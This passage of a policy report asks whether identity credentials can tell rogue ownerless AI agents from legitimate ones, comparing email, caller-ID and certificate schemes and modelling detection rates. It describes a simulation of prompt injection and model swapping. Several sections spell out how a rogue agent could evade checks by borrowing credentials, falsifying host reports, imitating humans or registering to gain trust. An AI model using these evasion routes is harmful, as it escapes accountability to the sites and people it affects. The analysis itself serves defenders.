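| Policy: rules on what the agent may read or change | 84% |

The identity layer had its greatest effect on an outside attacker with no credentials, raising the share of attempts stopped from 20% to 100%. Without the layer, attempts failed only when the model happened to refuse the request. The 100% figure follows almost directly from the rule, since the system rejects any request without a key before a model reads it.

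In another case, more relevant to ownerless agents, the attacker had a working key and a certificate from an authority outside the federation, much as an ownerless agent could have its own key and domain. The system stopped 56% of attempts with the identity layer and 53% without it. It stopped 100% when it also required a certificate from a member organisation, so nearly all of the improvement came from the membership requirement.

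When Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced an agent's model with another, only attestation, which compared the running model with the approved one, stopped the attack. The new model still did the job, so the other defences did not detect the swap. At every stage, about half of the attempts to plant hostile instructions in the data that agents read succeeded, as did about two-thirds of the attempts to combine private records from two offices. The system could only flag the attempts to combine records for later review, because they looked identical to a legitimate task.

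In the simulation, the checks worked together and didn't hinder ordinary work. Agents completed 92% of harmless tasks with all the defences and 91% without them. But the simulation shows little about how well the checks would work on the open internet.

The organisations had exchanged keys beforehand and all the harmless agents had credentials, so refusing anonymous visitors shut out no harmless ones. On the open web, it would shut out many. Suppose 100 rogue agents and 1 million legitimate ones visit a service, and 97.7% of the legitimate ones have no verified identity, as in Arkose's data. If none of the rogue agents had credentials, a rule against anonymous agents would stop all 100, but it would also stop 977,000 legitimate ones. Only about 1 in 9,800 of the refused agents would be rogue, hardly better than refusing agents at random.

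The arrangement would also be hard to extend. Eight organisations need 28 exchanges of keys for every pair to trust each other directly, and 10,000 organisations would need nearly 50 million. A larger network would probably need central authorities to vouch for its members, and an ownerless agent would then only have to satisfy the least careful authority.

The computer hosting an agent is another weak point. All eight organisations ran inside a single program that could inspect every agent. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, however, the calling agent's host reports the agent's model and instructions. They acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify this report. An ownerless agent with its own server would control the host, so it could falsify the report too.

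Finally, the attackers didn't adapt. The attacker without credentials never tried to get any, and none of them set up a front company or paid a member for access. An ownerless agent with money would have strong reason to try both.

### How the schemes compare

In the table, an ownerless agent "passes" if it could produce the proof without a real principal behind it, whether or not a site would let it in.

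| Scheme | What it proves | Who vouches | Could an ownerless agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth with its own domain | The holder of a key published at that address signed the request | Whoever controls the address | Yes, with a domain and a key |
| Web Bot Auth through a known platform | The request came through that platform | The platform | Yes, with an account there |
| OAuth on-behalf-of token | An account authorised the agent | The company that issued the account | Yes, if it can open or take over an account |
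| Delegation chain | Each grant stayed within the one before it | Whoever confirms the first key | Yes, if the site accepts any first key; otherwise it needs somebody's identity |
| ERC-8004 | The same wallet still controls the registry entry | Nobody, unless others add statements | Yes |
| SPIRE | A running program matches its registered description | The organisation that runs SPIRE | Only inside that organisation's systems, for example after its owner abandons it |
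| Secure hardware | Which code the chip loaded | The chip's maker | Yes |
| VET | The output came from the declared components | Notaries, chip makers and outside services | Yes |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | A member organisation issued the credential, and the reported software matches | The member organisation | Only with a member's credential |

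## Did identity schemes for email, phone calls and websites expose the abusers?

Engineers added ways to verify identity to email, phone calls and websites years before they tried this with AI agents. The schemes made it harder to use somebody else's name, but did much less to show who was dishonest. In all three systems, abusers obtained valid credentials in large numbers.

### Email

Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three checks now limit this. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sender's server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against the domain's published key. Either check can pass for a domain the reader never sees, so DMARC requires at least one to pass for the domain in the "From" line. As the Internet Society explains, the domain's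 owner can also use a DMARC policy to ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A bank can use these checks to stop strangers from sending mail in its name, but they don't stop a spammer who registers a new domain and sets up all three correctly. Spammers noticed this early. According to The Internet Patrol, the security company CipherTrust surveyed nearly 2 million emails from SPF's first years and found that 3.8% of spam passed SPF, compared with 2.8% of legitimate mail. A pass was therefore slight evidence that a message was spam.

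Honest senders were slower to adopt authentication. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) reports that only 15.9 million of 280.3 million active domains had DMARC records. More than half of those records were set to request no action when a message failed the check. That setting is recommended while owners are still correcting mistakes, but it does little to deter forgers.

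Mail companies could hardly refuse every message that failed the checks while so many honest senders were failing them. Google complained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (October 2023) that badly configured bulk senders let attackers "easily hide in their midst". The year before, Google had begun to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%.

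In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, to authenticate their mail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company has been stepping up enforcement since November 2025, including by rejecting mail that breaks the rules.

Senders complied quickly, with 2.5 million domains adding authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also cites Google's own figures of 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both figures describe the same change, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

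These figures count unauthenticated mail, not abusive mail. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports Cloudflare's data on the messages its email security service scans. In the third quarter of 2026, 89% of messages passed DMARC, slightly more than a year earlier. Over the same year, the share that Cloudflare classed as malicious rose from 5.4% to 10.7%, while spam fell from 7.4% to 4.5%. Cloudflare's customers or filters may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that authentication made anything worse.

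Malicious senders do pass the checks. In the second quarter, 14.7% of messages were malicious, but only 12.7% either failed DMARC or came from a domain with no policy. Even if all of that 12.7% was malicious, at least one malicious message in eight passed. The true share is probably much higher, because some of that 12.7% was surely honest mail from badly configured servers.

### Phone calls

Caller ID could be faked, like the "From" line of an email. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues explain in *Robocalls* (2026) that the phone network's signalling protocols have no built-in way to authenticate the calling number, so a fraudster can display a bank's. The remedy, STIR/SHAKEN, requires the phone company that puts a call on the network to sign it. The signature covers the calling number, the company's name and a grade of A, B or C for how well the company knows its customer. The Federal Communications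 Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, began to require this on 30 June 2021. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, and many older networks remain.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls in its American data arrived signed that month, the highest share the company has recorded. The data comes from hundreds of phone companies that use its software.

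| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither; it may only be passing on a call from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| No signature, or no grade reported | Nothing | 52.5% | About 3.5% |

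The last row is an estimate that assumes TransNexus's figure for robocalls, 3.2% of all calls, includes unsigned calls. Subtracting the graded robocalls then leaves a rate of about 3.5% among the remaining calls. On the same assumption, at least 43% of robocalls carried a signature, and 17% carried an A. An A is useful because it halves the chance that a call is a robocall. A missing signature is only weak evidence of a robocall, since unsigned calls are about as likely to be robocalls as calls with a B and less likely than calls with a C.

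Signatures are more common among calls that investigators trace on suspicion of a crime. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites a report by the conferencing company ZipDX that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces. It also cites a letter in which Numeracle, a caller-identity company, said that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level attestation.

Abusers get good grades because they pay the phone companies that grade their calls. Numeracle told the FCC that carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". In August the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave 71% of their calls an A. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used faked numbers and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Other wrong grades may be honest mistakes, for example when a caller goes through a reseller and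 the phone company may know only the reseller.

Companies have rarely lost the right to sign calls because they signed falsely. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that grants this right, reports more than 1,900 authorised companies, the smallest of which pay $450 a year. In 2025 it withdrew the right from 99 companies for unpaid fees, from another 99 for failing to supply the data that determines their fees, and from seven after the FCC removed them from its robocall database. It later reinstated 60 companies from the first two groups. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently removed a company on its own initiative for any reason except fees and missing data. The FCC also complains that the entry requirements don't include checking whether an applicant is a legitimate business.

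Robocalls to Americans averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most since 2019. Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that caller authentication has "not been effective". They say it can't fully authenticate calls that come from abroad or cross older circuits, and that robocallers have adapted. TransNexus told the FCC that the share of calls arriving with an authentication signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, partly because calls crossed older lines that lose the signature. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls, found that 84% of calls between the largest carriers were signed, but that abusers were exploiting smaller carriers that still ran older equipment.

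The signatures have helped investigators trace calls. Each one identifies the company that put the call on the network, so investigators can go straight to it instead of asking every carrier along the route. Just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls ZipDX analysed. But tracing stops calls only if carriers then refuse to carry them. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other carriers kept passing along scam calls from SK Teleco after numerous traces had led to that company.

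In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to block unsigned calls that arrive over internet connections, except emergency calls. Carriers would also have to collect details and identity documents for the people who own and run the phone companies whose calls they accept. The FCC asked for comments on whether blocking would push abusers onto the older networks, where nobody expects calls to be signed.

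### Websites

A website's certificate lets a browser open an encrypted connection and confirm that it has reached the domain in the address bar. The most common kind, a domain-validated certificate, proves only that the requester controls that domain. Someone running a phishing site, which imitates a bank or email provider to steal passwords, can therefore get a valid certificate for the site's misleading address.

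Few phishing sites bothered until certificates were free and automatic. The security firm PhishLabs tracked the change:

| Period | Phishing sites with certificates |
|---|---|
| July to September 2016 | 2.8% |
| July to September 2017 | 31.2% |
| July to September 2018 | 49.4% |
| January to March 2019 | 58% |
| October to December 2019 | 74% |

The first three figures are from PhishLabs' *49 Percent of Phishing Sites Now Use HTTPS* (2018), the fourth is from its *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS*, and the last is from its *Abuse of HTTPS on Nearly Three Fourths of All Phishing Sites*. The date for the last figure is from Vumetric's *Almost three-quarters of all phishing sites now use SSL protection* (2020). The 2017 figure is less certain than it looks, because an industry press release in Global Security Mag, *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing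 HTTPS*, had put it at almost a quarter, also from PhishLabs' data.

Free certificates clearly contributed to the rise in phishing sites with valid certificates. iTnews' *Digital certificate use by phishing sites spikes* reports that the security firm Netcraft blocked 47,500 such sites in the first three months of 2017. Let's Encrypt and Comodo, which issued free certificates automatically, had supplied 97% of the certificates.

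But Loeb (2017) notes that the surge coincided with new versions of Chrome and Firefox that warned users who typed a password into an unencrypted page, so a phishing site without a certificate now put its victims on guard. The warnings and the free certificates arrived too close together for these figures to separate their effects, and PhishLabs attributes the surge to both.

PhishLabs' founder, John LaCour, hoped that users had learned that a certificate "doesn't mean a site is legitimate". Netcraft worried that the warnings had made phishing more effective, since shoppers had learned to look for a padlock. Certificates still stopped eavesdroppers from reading or altering traffic, as designed, but they lost their value as a sign of honesty once nearly every site had one.

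### Cheap names and weak penalties

In all three cases, a valid credential proved a name or the right to use one, but not what its holder intended. The FCC (2025) observed that phone call authentication can show people whether a number is fake but "often does not let them know who is calling".

Abusers also adopted each credential when it was cheap, but low cost alone doesn't explain the timing. They seem to need a reason to want the credential too. SPF cost spammers almost nothing, yet most of their early mail didn't pass it, perhaps because few receivers were checking. Phishing sites adopted certificates in large numbers in the year that browsers began to penalise sites without them.

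Refusing unsigned traffic removes many careless but honest senders that abusers can hide among, and Google says its first email rule let it block malicious messages more precisely. But it also pushes abusers to sign. Defenders then have to rely on abusers' names getting a bad reputation, which works only if a new name costs more than the old one earned before anyone blocked it. Suppose a spammer pays $10 for a domain and sends 100,000 messages before mail companies block it. The domain cost a hundredth of a cent per message, so if the messages earned more than that on average, the spammer can profit by buying another.

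None of the three cases fully tests a scheme that both refuses unsigned traffic and punishes names used for abuse. Gmail comes closest, but its published results measure unauthenticated mail, so they don't show how much fraud its rules prevented. American phone companies have so far accepted unsigned calls and seldom expelled false signers, so their experience shows how a scheme performs largely without either measure.

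### Where agents differ

Spammers and phone fraudsters are people who conceal their identities. An ownerless agent has no such identity, so a website that demanded proof of a principal, not just a name, would force it to borrow or steal one. Credentials don't reveal intent, but that also matters less here because a trustworthy third party can check in advance whether an agent has an owner.

The phone system is a reason not to expect too much from this difference. Its A grade already required a company to know its customer, and abusers corrupted that part of the system. A platform that vouches for its own paying customers' agents has the same conflict of interest as a phone company.

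Self-supporting agents might also send far fewer messages than spammers and robocallers, who profit because each message costs so little. Such an agent might send a few dozen emails a day, far below Gmail's threshold for bulk senders. The 27,000 iLands agents would reach the threshold together if they shared a domain and about one in five wrote to a Gmail address each day, but none would come near it with separate domains.

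Low volume also makes names more expensive for agents. The average iLands agent costs about 23 cents a day to run, so a $10 domain would equal about six weeks of running costs, and the $450 that the smallest phone companies pay each year would equal more than five years. A rogue population could spread the cost by sharing one name among a thousand copies, but then a site that refused one copy would refuse them all.

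## Would agent identity separate ownerless agents from legitimate ones?

Agent identity could separate ownerless agents from legitimate ones if nearly every legitimate agent had a credential and hardly any ownerless agent could get one. In 2026 most legitimate agents have no credential, and an ownerless agent can get some kinds for the price of a domain name. A simple model shows how much each of these two problems matters.

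### What a missing signature means

Suppose a service deals with N legitimate agents and R rogue agents that have no owner. A share a of the legitimate agents sign their requests, and none of the rogue agents do. The unsigned agents are then all R rogue ones plus the legitimate ones that haven't adopted signing, which gives:

chance that an unsigned agent is rogue = R / (R + (1 − a)·N)

An unsigned agent is unlikely to be rogue unless nearly all legitimate agents sign. With 1 million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones that don't sign, the chance that an unsigned agent is rogue is 0.01% if no legitimate agents sign. It rises to 0.1% when 90% of legitimate agents sign, 1% at 99% and 9% at 99.9%. It reaches 50% only at 99.99%, when 100 legitimate agents remain unsigned.

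Signing is far below that level. Only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data disclosed a verified identity, and at that rate an unsigned agent would have about a 0.01% chance of being rogue. The quickest gain would come from Meta and OpenAI, which sent 89% of agent traffic by HUMAN's count and 97% by Clarity's. If both signed everything, and those shares held for the million agents in the example, the chance would rise to between 0.09% and 0.33%. Raising it further would mean persuading many small operators to sign, including some that the security firms don't yet recognise.

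Signatures are more useful alongside a behavioural test. Suppose a defender tests only unsigned agents, using the test from the earlier examples, which catches 90% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If no agents sign, 0.9% of the flagged agents are rogue. This rises to 8% if 90% of legitimate agents sign, and to 47% if 99% do. But the last agents to adopt signing are probably hobbyists' projects and other unusual software, which a test is more likely to flag. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of them, only 15% of the flagged agents would be rogue at 99% adoption.

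All of this assumes that the service knows which visitors are agents. People don't sign their requests, and Clarity's shops had about 1,100 human sessions for every agent session on their busiest day. Even if every legitimate agent signed, almost every unsigned visit would come from a person, so blocking all unsigned visits would mostly block people. Sample code published by Edge, which offers bot detection, instead sends signed agents to a separate channel, admits unsigned visitors whose behaviour looks human, and blocks the rest. An ownerless agent could get past this rule without any credential if it imitated a person well enough.

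### When rogue agents sign too

The model becomes less favourable if a share c of the rogue agents obtain valid credentials. The ratio of rogue to legitimate agents among the unsigned is then:

(R / N) × (1 − c) / (1 − a)

The table gives the chance that an unsigned agent is rogue, again with 1 million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones.

| Legitimate agents that sign | No rogue agents sign | Half of them sign | 90% of them sign |
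|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The gain from cutting the number of unsigned legitimate agents tenfold is lost if 90% of rogue agents also sign. The 90 signed rogue agents would also be hidden among about a million signed agents, which would be no easier to search than the original population. At today's adoption, a signature would be slightly suspicious if more than about one in 43 rogue agents had one, much as passing SPF was a sign of spam early on.

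Signed agents also tend to get the least scrutiny. Edge's *Verified Agents* promises to reserve aggressive treatment for automation that won't identify itself. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that default bot rules have historically exempted verified bots, though customers can now choose what to block. Cloudflare has since decided that identity isn't enough, and its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system that keeps checking whether verified bots follow a site's crawler instructions and slow down when a server tells them to. Those checks should catch crawlers that make too many requests, but an ownerless agent that shopped at an ordinary pace would probably pass them.

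How many rogue agents could get a credential depends on what it requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1 million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones. An easy-to-get credential, such as a key published on a domain, reaches 99% of the legitimate agents and 90% of the rogue ones. A stricter credential that requires proof of a principal reaches 90% of the legitimate agents and 10% of the rogue ones. In both cases about 0.1% of the agents without a credential are rogue, so a stricter requirement doesn't necessarily make a missing credential better evidence that an agent is rogue. A site that refused agents without the easy-to-get credential would stop 10 rogue agents and turn away 10,000 legitimate ones. If it required the stricter credential, it would stop 90 rogue agents and turn away 100,000 legitimate ones.

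### Agents that honestly have no owner

Even a perfect test of whether an agent has an owner would group harmless ownerless agents with rogue ones. If every legitimate agent with an owner had credentials, and the only agents without them were 100 rogue agents and 1,000 harmless ownerless ones, about 9% of the agents without credentials would be rogue. Further adoption by owned agents couldn't raise that figure, because they would all have credentials already.

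Some companies already serve agents without asking who owns them. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, 2026) describes a service that lets an agent put a website or program online without anyone signing up. The agent gets a temporary account and a link to pass to a person. Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody claims it through the link within 60 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that rate limits and abuse checks also apply. To stay online this way, an ownerless agent would need 24 new accounts a day for each copy, so the service is poorly suited to sustaining a rogue population. It does make it more normal for an agent to run without a visible owner for up to an hour.

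A site could also admit an agent based on payment instead of its identity. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August, with identity optional. The announcement extends Cloudflare's paid access from crawlers to any caller.

Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, goes further and proposes a permanent category for agents with no principal. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It uses a transparency service, which is a log that its operator can add to but not rewrite, and which gives each entrant a receipt. Registration has five steps:

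1. The agent submits a signed statement that names the agent itself as both the registrant and the beneficiary. The field in its credential that would normally identify the party it acts for is null, or empty.
2. The service replies with code 402, a price and a place to send the money.
3. The agent pays from its own funds, for example through x402.
4. The agent resubmits the statement with proof of payment, and the service admits it if the proof is valid and the operator's other rules allow it.
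5. The service returns a receipt. From then on, the agent can earn a share of the fee whenever somebody pays to look up its identity record.

If payment decides who gets in, the service must record the proof of payment in the log or authenticate it, so that an auditor can check each decision. An operator can instead charge for the right to apply, which works more like a limit on the number of applications.

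An agent could abuse the last step by paying for its own record and reporting the money as income. To limit this, Morrison recommends ignoring payments where the payer and payee have the same record, counting only the amount left after fees, and capping an agent's total credit based on the fees it has paid. Morrison also recommends requiring an active membership that satisfies the operator's proof-of-personhood or proof-of-work requirement. Proof of work means spending computing power on a puzzle.

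With a 5% fee, two agents passing the same money back and forth would lose 5% each time, and the limit on credit would stop them from reporting large earnings. The first rule alone would achieve much less, since two copies of a rogue agent could have separate records. Most x402 payments already pass between linked wallets, so operators would need the other rules too. Morrison leaves it to operators to set the prices and limits.

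An empty owner field doesn't prove that an agent has no owner. A fraudster could leave it empty to avoid responsibility, so someone would have to check for a hidden owner, which is harder than confirming a named one.

Morrison also compared four other drafts and found that none fully provides for ownerless agents. Singla's Agent Identity Protocol requires a verifiable principal at the start of every delegation chain. The architecture draft for workload identity requires systems to distinguish an agent's autonomous requests from delegated ones, but defines the principal only as a user or a service. Parecki's draft lets an agent act "on its own behalf" but doesn't explain how it would register or get paid. Niyikiza's draft, which narrows permissions as agents pass them on, doesn't address ownerless agents. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), another draft, likewise treats the assumption that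 every identity has a human or an organisation behind it as increasingly obsolete.

Morrison's proposal is an independent submission for information only, not a standard. No IETF area director is responsible for it, and the draft expires on 8 January 2027. Morrison is still developing the software for it.

### Would an open category help defenders?

An open category would help defenders if harmless ownerless agents registered more readily than rogue ones. In the group of 1,000 harmless ownerless agents and 100 rogue ones, about 9% are rogue. If 900 harmless agents and 50 rogue ones register, a third of the unregistered agents are rogue. If 95 rogue agents register instead of 50, only about 5% of the unregistered agents are rogue, and an unregistered agent is less likely to be rogue than a registered one.

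Even then, registration would gather the rogue agents in a group small enough to investigate by hand. About 1 in 10 agents in that group would be rogue, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in the crowd they came from. A careful rogue agent would therefore avoid the register and borrow an owner's credential instead, unless registration gave it something it couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as customers.

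The effect therefore depends on how sites treat registered agents. If sites limit what these agents may do and watch them closely, registration helps defenders and gives harmless ownerless agents an honest way to do business. If sites treat a registration receipt like any other valid credential, rogue agents can gain trust just by registering. Close monitoring would also become impractical if millions of agents registered, and rogue agents could again hide among them.

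Morrison's draft acknowledges the risk of mass registration and advises operators to base the registration price on how much a registered agent could earn. That should deter agents that register only to collect lookup fees, but a price high enough to stop a rogue population might also exclude a harmless agent that earns a few dollars a month. An operator could raise the price with each registration from the same source of funds, but only if it could tell that the registrations shared a source.

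### The cost of universal signing

Signing becomes informative only when almost everyone does it, which is also when it could most harm people and programs that can't or won't sign. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects to Web Bot Auth for this reason. It supports protecting websites from crawlers that overload them, but fears that cryptographic identification would let sites block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. Researchers, archivists, start-ups and accessibility tools might lose access.

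The protocol lets anyone publish a key, and a site could use it just to limit each visitor's request rate. But EFF is concerned about what sites do with the identities, and the model supports that concern. At 90% adoption, a site has little to gain from refusing unsigned agents. At 99.9%, refusing them would still turn away ten legitimate agents for every rogue one, probably including agents from many of the small projects that EFF wants to protect.

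Identifying an agent can also expose the person using it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview the employer mustn't discover. A record of the visits would show only that the person had looked at airline websites, while the instructions reveal the medical condition and the job search. Flanagan worries that services could combine such details if they all saw the same identifier, or if they could link the agents one person uses.

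Flanagan replies by separating the questions a service needs to answer. An airline may need to know that an agent has authority to spend $400, but not necessarily who gave that authority. This would help people who use agents, but a site might then learn that a principal exists without learning the principal's name.

Another objection is to the power of the companies that decide which agents pass. Tech Policy Press warned in July 2025 that Cloudflare could in effect set policy for much of the internet. According to Cloudflare's documentation, an operator applies for its bot to become verified, and if Cloudflare refuses, the operator has to contact support to learn why because the dashboard doesn't display the reason. Cloudflare can also remove a bot from its global allowlist, for example if the bot has unpatched security flaws or its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

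Site owners can still make their own rules, and a list of approved agents is useful to a small shop that can't investigate each visitor. But a shop that relies on the list accepts Cloudflare's judgement of agents it has never seen. Competing lists would reduce any one company's power but give small developers more applications to complete.

In early 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which excluded small developers' low-traffic bots however well they behaved. Cloudflare now asks bots to identify themselves honestly and behave well, and its current documentation no longer lists a traffic minimum.

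Open-source agents can be signed, and Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included one, Block's Goose. But developers can't put a private key in software that anyone can download, because anyone could copy the key and sign with it. Each user needs a separate key or has to send traffic through a company that signs it. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's November proposals for trusted delegation mainly concern remotely hosted agents and treat agents on a user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, separately. People who run their own agents may therefore be among the last to get a standard way to prove whom their agents work for.

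### Anonymous credentials

Anonymous credentials let a visitor prove something about itself without revealing who it is. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that large crawlers can reasonably identify themselves, while people and the assistants acting for them should be able to stay anonymous. It describes a conflict between decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, in which a system can easily have two of them but not all three.

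Mozilla (2026) describes a design intended to achieve all three, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it began sketching out with Cloudflare, Chrome and others in May. It works as follows:

1. A service that already knows a user, called an Anchor, gives the user's browser some endorsements. The user might qualify by having a paid subscription, an account in good standing or a verified phone number.
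2. When the user visits a new site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a Moderator, which sets the site's limits and is often the site itself. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts issued the endorsement, but not which one.
3. On each visit, the browser presents the credential. The Moderator checks that a hidden balance is high enough and returns an updated credential, with a higher balance for good behaviour or a lower one for bad.

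The Moderator never sees the exact balance and can't use the credential to link visits. It cuts off an abusive visitor by not returning an updated credential. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or the company running the agent could become an Anchor and vouch for it.

This answers much of the privacy objection, but PACT tests whether a visitor has something scarce, not whether it has an owner. An ownerless agent with a paid subscription would qualify. The cost would slow the growth of a rogue population, since a $5 monthly subscription for each copy would add about 70% to the 23 cents a day it costs to run an average iLands agent. Copies could share a subscription to save money, but they might have to take turns. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* describes a kind of token PACT could use, which only one request can use at a time. This would hamper spammers much more than freelancers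 making a few requests a day.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same techniques to bots. In its design, an Anchor might check that a bot's operator is a registered corporation. A site would then learn that the bot had passed the check, but not which company ran it. This comes closest to an anonymous test of whether a bot has a principal, provided that the Anchor checks properly and the principal isn't a front.

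If bots are anonymous, a site can't keep a list of which ones to allow or block, or audit a particular bot's behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that a bot could collect many credentials if registration were cheap and undemanding, and that patterns of misuse would be harder to detect. This matters for rogue populations because finding one copy is most useful when it leads to the others. If a thousand copies shared an ordinary signing key, a defender who caught one could search for others using that key. If they used anonymous credentials, the defender would have to find another shared trait, such as an internet address.

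Anonymous credentials could also create new gatekeepers. The blog rud.is (2026) accepts most of PACT's privacy mathematics but objects that research crawlers, archivers, Tor users and small browsers could lose access because no issuer vouches for them. Mozilla answers that visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they can now. It concedes that sites might trust only a few well-known Anchors, particularly because careless Anchors are hard to spot when endorsements hide who issued them. It suggests collecting encrypted reports that would reveal how much abuse came through each Anchor without identifying any visitor.

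Cloudflare also acknowledges the risk that sites could use a system built to prove one fact to demand proof of others. A site that now requires proof of a solved CAPTCHA might later require proof of an approved device. Cloudflare proposes that developers abandon any method that stops people from using the web with a device or browser they built themselves.

None of this is ready for general use. The IETF set up a mailing list for the underlying protocols in May, but not a working group. Mozilla says the system still needs thorough security and privacy analysis, and Rescorla and Barnes say much the same about theirs. Schlesinger says that Cloudflare and Google are exploring the tokens as a way to limit how many requests AI agents can make.

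### What identity offers without classification

Identity can be useful even when it doesn't reveal which agents are rogue. When a signed agent causes trouble, a site can immediately see which key holder to contact. On the German wiki, 103 days passed between the first post and the report that named OpenAI. A signature would have helped there only if it had covered the route the agents took to the wiki. A company could make that more likely by signing traffic where it leaves the company's network, so that an agent couldn't choose to go unsigned, and by blocking every other way out.

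Signatures also protect operators from blame for other people's agents. If an operator signed every request, a site could dismiss any unsigned request in that operator's name as an impostor's. Sites can't yet do this for Muse because it signs only some of its requests, so an unsigned one might still be genuine.

Many agents share a platform, so knowing the platform may not be enough to tell an ownerless agent from a legitimate one. Cloudflare calls these platforms "intermediaries" and warns that a site may trust the operator without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presents a dashboard where a site's staff can use Hashed User IDs, which are codes for individual accounts, to investigate and block an abusive account. Staff can connect an account's actions over time without knowing a name, which helps against an ownerless agent that keeps using the same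 account.

Revocation can raise λ_takedown, the rate at which defenders remove copies. Suppose a rogue population grows because it starts 50 copies a week and defenders find only 20. If each copy they find leads to an account that supports ten copies, and the platform closes the account, defenders remove up to 200 copies a week and the population shrinks. The population could give each copy its own account, but that would take more resources. Revocation stops a copy only where the copy needs the credential.

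A credential that expires unless the owner renews it would cut off abandoned agents even if nobody noticed they were abandoned. If credentials last 30 days and owners die or lose interest at random times, their agents lose access after 15 days on average. The owner has to approve each renewal personally, because software that renewed the credential automatically would keep an abandoned agent going. Owners would have to do this 12 times a year for every agent, so sites might reasonably require it only for agents that can spend money or open accounts.

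Even in Morrison's register, the operator can revoke an agent's right to earn. The agent's original entry stays in the log, so investigators can still see when it joined and how it paid. But the draft doesn't specify who would compensate a customer the agent had cheated.

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends on a trip or discloses a secret, a record of who authorised it and what it did can help determine who should pay. Loosemore recommends that services send people a receipt for each action their agents take, so they can challenge the action or stop the agent. An ownerless agent has nobody to receive the receipt, and its signature can be traced only to a key and perhaps a wallet, which may hold no money.

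The company that vouched for the agent would then be the nearest party to hold liable. If platforms had to pay for damage by agents whose owners they couldn't name, they would have a stronger reason to check their customers than phone companies have had to check callers. But they would also have a reason to turn away hobbyists and small firms whose identities cost more to verify than their business is worth.
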